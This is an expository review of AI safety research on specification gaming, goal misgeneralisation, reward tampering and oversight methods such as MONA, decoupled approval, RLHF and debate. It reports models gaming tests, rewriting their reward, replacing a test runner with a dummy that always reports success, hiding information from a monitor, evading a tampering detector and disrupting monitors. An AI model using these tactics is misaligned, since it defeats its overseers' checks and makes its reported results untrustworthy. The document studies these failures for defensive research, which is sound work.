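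Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes both of his papers on AUP as part of an argument about agents that gain power. The topics are closely related, because an agent with a greater ability to reach almost any goal has more power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses AUP as a method of oversight. It replaces the learned values with arbitrary scoring functions, which a language model can supply, and adjusts the weight λ while the system runs to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The weight therefore doesn't have to be guessed, as it was in the box example, though someone still has to say which outcomes are bad.

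## Collected cases of specification gaming, from the 2018 list to deployed systems

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Victoria Krakovna, 2018) merged several scattered lists into one public spreadsheet, with a short summary and a source for each case. Nobody had planned the loopholes in these cases, unlike in a gridworld, where the designers add a loophole on purpose and the test can only show whether an agent will use it.

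Anyone can propose a case through an online form. Krakovna checks that it fits, tidies the summary and credits the contributor. *Specification gaming examples in AI* includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. Deciding what qualifies is a judgement call, and a formal definition came only later, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

The list began with about 30 cases. Readers had sent in another 20 by around the start of 2020, and DeepMind counted about 60 that April. Growth then slowed, and a later copy has 62 cases, none published after 2021. Victoria Krakovna estimated that collecting the first 50 took her about ten hours, because other people had done the hard work of finding them. Fourteen of the 62 come from a 2018 survey of surprises in simulated evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues. The oldest cases involve Eurisko,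 a program from the early 1980s. Krakovna's profile at MATS, a research training programme, now lists specification gaming among her past research.

Krakovna found that people who hear of one case tend to reply that the designers could just close the loophole. Fifty cases make that reply less convincing, because they come from many kinds of algorithm and task, and each loophole was obvious only afterwards. The list is good evidence that the failure keeps recurring, but it can't show how often, because nobody submits training runs in which nothing odd happened. The list might look much the same whether one run in ten produced an exploit or one in ten thousand. People also send in cases that amuse them, and Krakovna thought the list had spread partly because it was fun to read.

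Some cases are better documented than others. The case of a robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors on the back, comes from a tweet by its owner. In another, an agent made a key reappear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but according to the entry, this may be an intended feature of the game.

### Three exploits

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website, used the collection to ask why these failures happen.

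In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised its bottom face to the same height as stacking would and was much easier than picking it up and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

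The boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* failed to race as intended because of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, but it went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

An older case on the list, a simulated bicycle from 1998, makes the mechanism easy to calculate. Its designers rewarded progress towards a goal but did not penalise moving away. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre towards the goal. A loop with 5 metres towards it and 5 metres away then earns 5 points a lap for ever, and the bicycle did learn to ride in circles. Shaping is safe if it is *potential-based*. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move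 from s to s′. Over an unlimited run, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except the first score cancels, so the total is the same whatever the agent does, and circling gains nothing.

In the third case, researchers wanted a simulated hand to grasp a ball. Instead of writing a reward, they trained a reward model on the judgements of people who watched the hand on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Learning the reward from people removes the need to list every condition, but the agent can then exploit differences between what the judges see and what has happened.

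### Ingenuity and its other causes

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the flipped block and a brilliant solution come from the same ability. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised human experts with move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. The surprise was welcome because the program's objective, winning at Go, was exactly what its designers wanted. An algorithm that searches well will also find unexpected solutions when its objective is wrong, while a weaker algorithm might miss the exploit and do something closer to what people meant. They conclude that specifying tasks correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

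They admit that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution, so some cases on the list are hard to place. Eurisko won a naval war game two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. This looks a lot like move 37 if the aim was to win under the published rules, and counts as gaming only if the aim was to build a sensible fleet.

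Krakovna and colleagues name two further causes. The first is false assumptions about the task. Many agents exploit simulator bugs, like the walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but designers can make similar mistakes there, such as assuming that a traffic system's software has no security holes. The second is the assumption that an agent cannot affect its own objective, which is false when reward tampering is possible.

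### When the objective is right

These explanations all attribute the failure to the specification, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

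The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the right had always led there in the levels it had seen and was apparently easier to learn. Rewriting the reward would not help, because it was already correct. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably, but designers have to guess beforehand which features to vary.

Raw success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%). The agent ran into some coins on its way and carried on past others.

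DeepMind's safety group extended the idea of goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but competently pursues a different goal that fitted its training equally well. The group gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown letters, in which the model asks for the missing values before answering. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?". In a 3D world, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a guide that visited them in a wrong order, it followed the guide and did far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could see its own negative rewards.

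Shah and colleagues use three objectives to separate the failures, an idea they take from Ortega's 2018 article:

- The *ideal* objective is what the designers wish for.
- The *design* objective is what they actually train on.
- The *revealed* objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

In specification gaming, the design objective differs from the ideal objective, and in goal misgeneralisation, the revealed objective differs from the design objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once.

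In language models, specification gaming is often hard to tell from goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. If its training had hardly covered such requests, it may have learned to be informative whatever the harm, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the training signal itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations. They also acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is. Krakovna's list is also weak evidence of how likely specification gaming is, for a different reason.

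### Counting cases in language models

By 2025 language models were working as coding agents, and evaluators could run them many times on the same task and report the share of runs that involved specification gaming, instead of describing single cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from MIRI, collects such figures from METR, the code-editor company Cursor and the research group Transluce.

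| Who counted | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Reward hacking under five versions of a prompt | 70–95% of attempts |
| METR, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 trying to reward hack on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | About 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 finding a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of successful solutions |
| Transluce, 2026 | Severe cheating, such as overstating success or evading monitoring | Nearly 2% of recorded coding sessions |

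These figures measure different things. Cursor's share leaves out failed attempts, and an AI auditor decided which solutions the model had looked up. Transluce examined real sessions and counted only severe cases under this heading. The table therefore doesn't show that coding agents cheat most of the time, or only 2% of the time.

Anthropic has published exploit rates for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models in realistic coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) object in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that Anthropic gave few details and did not release the tests, so outsiders cannot reproduce the rates. They built and released eight settings of their own.

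In one setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The model learns that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating it. The gaming score is the rate at which it leaves out the link for angry customers minus the rate for friendly ones, so a model that omits it 40% of the time for angry customers and 10% for friendly ones scores 30%. Negative differences count as zero, so chance variation can push the score above zero but never below it, and a small score is weak evidence of gaming.

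Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the two Claude models the least. In all four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the trained model gamed more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater competence, since some models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

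Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up, substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. More general requests did not reduce it in METR's 2025 test. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended.

The 2020 article's expectation that better algorithms would make the problem harder has partly held up. Exploits have become more elaborate, but the evidence on their frequency is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except OpenAI's; that one benchmark found the same, except for Claude; and that another found the reverse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted bugs and other loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A model's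 overall rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators picked.

Some catalogues now also report how many tasks were examined. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) started from 1,860 tasks for coding agents and confirmed that 331 of them, about 18%, could be passed by a hack. The prompt told the agents to look for hacks, so the figure describes how many tasks have loopholes, not how often an agent would exploit them unasked. *RH-Detect* (2026) merged eleven public collections into one benchmark, much as Krakovna had merged lists in 2018. The benchmark is meant to have similar numbers of hacked and clean responses in each category, which is useful for testing detectors but means it can't show how often hacking occurs.

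The most serious known case came from an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents tried to get the test's scorer to accept cheating.

### Who took the idea from DeepMind

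Two of these works credit earlier work at DeepMind. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Krakovna's 2020 article for the term in the first sentence of their introduction, though the citation is not fully independent because Lindner, who advised the project, works at Google DeepMind. Rogero, who works at MIRI, credits DeepMind's researchers with chronicling the early examples, including the boat and the robot hand.

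Shared vocabulary alone is much weaker evidence of the list's influence. *Terminal Wrench*, *RH-Detect* and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* all use the term "reward hacking", which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used in 2016. Engineers also ran into the behaviour on their own, as with the evolved radio circuit. In another such case on the list, from 2013, the software repair program GenProg would pass if its output matched a stored file, so it deleted the file and output nothing.

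The origin of goal misgeneralisation is easier to trace. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then changed the name to the one Shah and colleagues used. Langosco and colleagues' experiments came before the paper by Shah and colleagues, which cites them along with earlier work by Evan Hubinger and others on trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. DeepMind had a part in both papers, since Orseau, who worked there, co-authored the experimental one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adopts the new name and cites Shah and colleagues for it. For the older problem of misspecified goals, it cites a 2021 paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner instead of DeepMind's article.

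## Experiments on reward tampering, from simulations to language models

Most agents in Krakovna's collection exploited a scoring process without changing it. Reward tampering, in which the agent changes the scoring process itself, was mainly theoretical until 2020, when six DeepMind researchers built a simulation to test whether trained agents would do it.

### A score made of blocks

In an ordinary simulation, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers the agent's reward, so tampering is impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. Its agents move around a 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the score. Pushing one block makes the next reading false, while moving the other makes the next reading and every later one false. The researchers use the true reward only for evaluation, like the hidden score in the gridworlds.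 They meant the blocks to represent anything that carries feedback in the real world, including a user whose preferences an assistant could change.

In the main task, the agent collects apples. A small apple is worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should pick the small ones first. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to carry them around, because moving a block changed the reading far more than an apple did. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator left the blocks alone, though in theory it could have jammed the blocks that transmitted the demonstrations to make the demonstrations easier to copy.

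### Feedback on a different action

The same six researchers tested a remedy in a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). It built on Christiano's 2014 idea of an agent that does what its overseer would approve of. A supervisor scores each action for its long-term usefulness, and the agent maximises only the score for the present step. The paper added *decoupling*, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at every step, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, the *query*. Training changes only the probability of the query.

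In an invented example, an agent picks an apple half the time and pushes a block half the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the apple and 0 for the push, but a push adds 10 to the next value the blocks show.

| Action carried out | Reading if the query is the apple | Reading if the query is the push |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 |
| Push | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Without decoupling, the agent always queries the action it carries out, so it sees 1 for the apple and 10 for the push and learns to push. With decoupling, a push inflates the readings for both queries equally, so the apple still scores 1 higher, which is the true difference. Uesato and colleagues proved that under this kind of corruption the average training update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

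The proof assumes the corruption is the same size whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions that raise the feedback specifically on themselves, as when an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded is good.

They trained several agents on the apple task and counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

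| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably accidental. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to that level, but most of the improvement, from 78% to 18%, came from approval and one-step optimisation without decoupling. Those agents tampered when a block happened to lie on their route but did not seek one out. In the versions based on Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

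The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages of only two training runs. A more serious limitation is that the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. This supervisor could therefore identify the best action at nearly every moment, which people will not be able to do when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

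### Language models that rewrite their reward

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward tampering in language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that were progressively easier to game, starting with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Then they gave it a task in which it could rewrite its own reward function, which no earlier task had trained it to do. The model rewrote the function in less than 1% of episodes, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments. Neither retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour.

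A rate of, say, 0.5% is low for a finished product, but in training it means five successful examples in every thousand episodes, which further reinforcement could amplify. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that the sequence was artificial and may never arise in ordinary training. The experiment showed that a model can generalise from flattery to tampering, but not whether normal development would produce one that does.

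*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) isolated the cause more cleanly, with a comparison much like the one in REALab. In both conditions, language models answered the same prompts and graded their own answers. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in the other the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the grade was the reward, rewards rose close to the maximum while accuracy stayed low, most clearly in summarisation. The conditions differed only in the model's control over its reward, so that control caused the extra grade inflation. Some models improved at the task while inflating their grades, so rising accuracy does not rule out tampering.

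### Reward hacking in production training

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's own model training. They gave the models information about some exploits, either in the prompt or by first training them on synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that mentioned the exploits. The models learned to use the exploits during reinforcement learning and then also behaved badly on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Preventing the hacking helped, as did more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the exploits as acceptable.

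Outsiders could not repeat this experiment with Anthropic's models and environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. For comparison, they trained models the same way with the exploits disabled. In the prompted version, they described the exploits and told the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to do so under most training settings. With synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models did.

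The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues measured it as the average rate of bad behaviour on six tests. The highest score in the document-based version was 12.8%, for a small Olmo model, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test. Its average on the other five was about 2.4%. The comparison model, which had no exploits to learn, also drifted somewhat towards bad behaviour, which makes the increase harder to interpret. A larger Olmo model scored only about 6%, though its increase over the comparison was clearer. In a third version, which combined documents and prompts because of a configuration mistake, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

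Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment score of two models. Anthropic had reported no such effect. Some of the misbehaviour in such experiments may therefore come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from the hacking itself.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes and let the models find the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. In one environment, the tests could not be overwritten, and Yudelson and Ivanov expected each task to need its own trick. GPT-OSS instead replaced bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy that always reported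 success, which is reward tampering in the strict sense.

After training, both models cheated more often on coding tasks unlike those they had trained on, but they still scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, as they had before. The one exception was that Kimi occasionally disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models during training that reward hacking was profoundly unsafe, so that every exploit would also be disobedient. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, and the misalignment scores did not change.

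Training on examples of insecure code, without reinforcement learning, did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were not simply immune. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They also suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. The British finding about documents alone fits that suggestion. But Yudelson and Ivanov concede that their training may have been too weak. The three studies also differ in models, environments and training settings, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

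The evidence that the cheating itself spreads is more consistent. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments to train a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, including versions that had first been through *character training*, which is meant to give a model stable values. The models were then tested on coding problems whose tests had been altered to contradict the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the models from learning to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating learned in a small test environment carried over to two standard sets of programming problems, though at lower rates on the harder set, where cheating was also more difficult.

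### Training one step at a time

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing an exploit and changing the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method for exploits that no overseer would notice. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Like approval in the apple task, it takes long-term planning away from the training algorithm and gives it to an overseer:

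1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The overseer scores how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training adjusts the step using only its immediate reward and the overseer's score.
4. The agent takes the next step, and training treats it in the same way, on its own.

For the action at step i, the quantities that the two kinds of training maximise are

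ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

A multi-step exploit requires an early action that is rewarded only later. Ordinary training credits that action with the later reward, but MONA does not.

One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera that ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If pushing in one box takes 6 steps, the total is 0.94. If blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes 15 steps, the total is 1.85, so an ordinary learner prefers that plan. Under MONA, the push that blocks the camera loses the agent 0.01 and earns little approval, because the overseer does not see how it helps to get a box into the hole.

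| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development: a model writes tests, then code that must pass them | Writes correct but trivial tests; high measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code on independent tests |
| Loan applications: a model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Hides the nationality in the wording | Decides without the nationality |
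| Camera Dropbox | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without information about nationality. It described a Welsh applicant's loan as small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, it stressed how little money was left after expenses. When the researchers changed only the nationality label, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did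 not.

One run accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results hardly changed. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information to itself, but weak evidence that monitoring causes it to do so.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both methods received the same feedback at each step. But the researchers built the environments to bring out the failure. In the coding environment, they told the model in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because Gemini was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues report in an appendix that another environment gave inconclusive results. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series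 of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but kept returning to honest competition.

MONA depends on the overseer judging each step by how it looks, not by its results. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the outcome served as the approval score. The reward hacking returned because the model learned to slant its summaries in ways the frozen copy picked up. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the coding environment, the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers to its own tests.

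MONA reduces an agent's capability, and an agent trained with it will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained conventionally. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval score reflects how well that expert would do from each new state, and that the agent is optimal if the approval score has perfect foresight. Without that foresight, it will miss strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Finding AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would be "difficult, if not impossible". Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think monitoring is enough, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

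Developers can also choose an intermediate setting by optimizing over a fixed number of future steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. With a noisy approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reran the gridworld from Google DeepMind's public code and confirmed the original contrast. It also replaced the ideal overseer with a classifier trained to decide what to approve. The hacking did not return, but the agent learned the task poorly. This suggests that, at least in a gridworld of sixteen squares, the loss in capability will depend heavily on how good the learned overseer is.

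### Which experiments grew from DeepMind's theory

The 2020 experiments clearly came out of DeepMind's safety groups. Everitt, Krakovna and Legg had worked on the 2017 theory of corrupted rewards, and Kumar and colleagues extended its formal model from rewards to feedback of any kind. Decoupling also comes from that theory, which included the idea of learning about one state while in another.

Among the later work, MONA has the best-documented links to earlier DeepMind research. Its proof that the agent has no incentive to control future states relies on the graphical test from "Agent Incentives", which it cites by theorem number. Farquhar had earlier written the paper on path-specific objectives with Carey and Everitt. MONA cites decoupled approval as a similar approach, and its acknowledgements thank both Everitt and Uesato. Shah, its senior author, had discussed decoupled approval with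 Uesato's group in 2020. Some of the ideas came from outside DeepMind. MONA and decoupled approval both draw on Christiano's approval-directed agents, and Camera Dropbox adapts a toy model that Armstrong published in 2015.

Anthropic's studies are harder to trace to DeepMind. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* shares the term "reward tampering" with DeepMind's 2019 paper, but nothing in the earlier work resembles its sequence of training tasks. There was also a personal link in the other direction, as Uesato and colleagues thanked Evan Hubinger, later a co-author of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, for extensive discussions. By 2025 Uesato had moved to Anthropic, and he and Leike co-wrote the company's study of production training. They may well have brought the question of reward tampering with them, but the method did not come from REALab, which had no language models, synthetic documents or tests of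 wider misbehaviour.

The open replications are based on Anthropic's study. Golechha and colleagues set out to reproduce it, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies its design to four other open models. Both replications train on CodeContests, a set of programming problems that came from DeepMind's work on coding ability, so its use doesn't show that the safety groups influenced them. Yudelson and Ivanov were motivated by an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training could lead to disaster.

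Other papers have weaker links to DeepMind's work. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites both DeepMind's 2019 paper and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, but these citations show only familiarity with the theory, not that the work needed it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* uses "decoupling" in a different sense, to mean separating a model's grade from its reward.

Xiaomi's engineers met the problem while training a coding model. Their report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes agents that repaired software by finding and copying the published fix. The engineers added training examples against such behaviour and removed leaked solutions from the training environments. They then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits, and repeated the process until it found none. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of patching to fail once systems find exploits that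 their overseers cannot recognise. A developer training coding agents on a large scale would have had to do something similar even if DeepMind had never studied tampering.

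## Experiments on human and AI oversight

MONA and decoupled approval both need an overseer whose scores are sound. Other experiments, starting in 2017, tested possible sources of such scores. The first used people's judgements of short videos, and later ones gave people AI help or had weaker AI systems judge stronger ones.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write a reward function for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on this to train agents that never saw the true score. Three processes run at once:

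1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever a *reward model*, a network that predicts reward, scores highly.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to predict the person's choices.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip. If the scores add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

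e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first clip. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference counts. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

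On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. Results varied more on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat a standard learner because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked on tasks with no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that people made in less than an hour.

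The person giving feedback has to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly.

### Agents that help people judge

Comparisons work only if the person can tell which behaviour is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research agenda around the method and proposes a way past this limit. It assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

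In *recursive reward modelling*, a person trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent on a harder task, and so on. If the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, reading the whole book for every reward would take too long, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are narrower than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants directly.

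If no assistant checks some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may push that aspect in any direction. Errors may also build up from one level to the next. In a hypothetical case where each level kept 95% of the previous level's accuracy, ten levels would leave about 60%. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow like this or training could dampen them. They also warned that carrying out the agenda would not guarantee alignment.

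### Sparrow

DeepMind's best-known early use of human feedback on a language model was Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. To make the raters' job easier, they broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice, and showed raters the web passages behind Sparrow's factual answers.

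Sparrow's raters chose the best of several replies in some conversations, and in others tried to get the model to break one rule they had been given. Training then rewarded replies that people would probably prefer and penalised probable rule violations. The finished Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the adversarial conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found that evidence plausible and supportive 78% of the time.

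Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules separately than when they judged one general rule against harm. Their agreement was 0.53 for the separate rules and 0.37 for the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was because web searches often turned up convincing support for bad answers. They had also collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters' well-being.

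Reinforcement learning made Sparrow more likely than the original model to give stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. This kind of bias shows up only across many answers, so a rater who judges one conversation at a time cannot catch it.

### Weak judges and strong models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of human judges. The researchers compared three procedures in which a judge chooses between two answers to a question. In direct answering, the judge decides alone. In *consultancy*, one stronger model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of different strength.

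| Task type | What the judge lacks | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive: questions about an article | The article, which the debaters can quote | Better, except with the weakest judge; worse than letting the judge read the article |
| Closed: mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Only ability | Better with GPT-3.5; no clear difference with Gemini Pro 1.0; worse with the weakest and strongest judges |
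| Multimodal: questions with images | Only ability | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on all three types, but consultancy was easy to beat. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in 2023 experiments with human judges, Julian Michael and colleagues found that many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point out that evidence.

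Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose its side. On closed tasks it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would score 84% without catching any mistakes. Debate did not raise overall accuracy here, but judges caught far more of the stronger model's errors in debate than in consultancy. For training, catching errors matters more than overall accuracy, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

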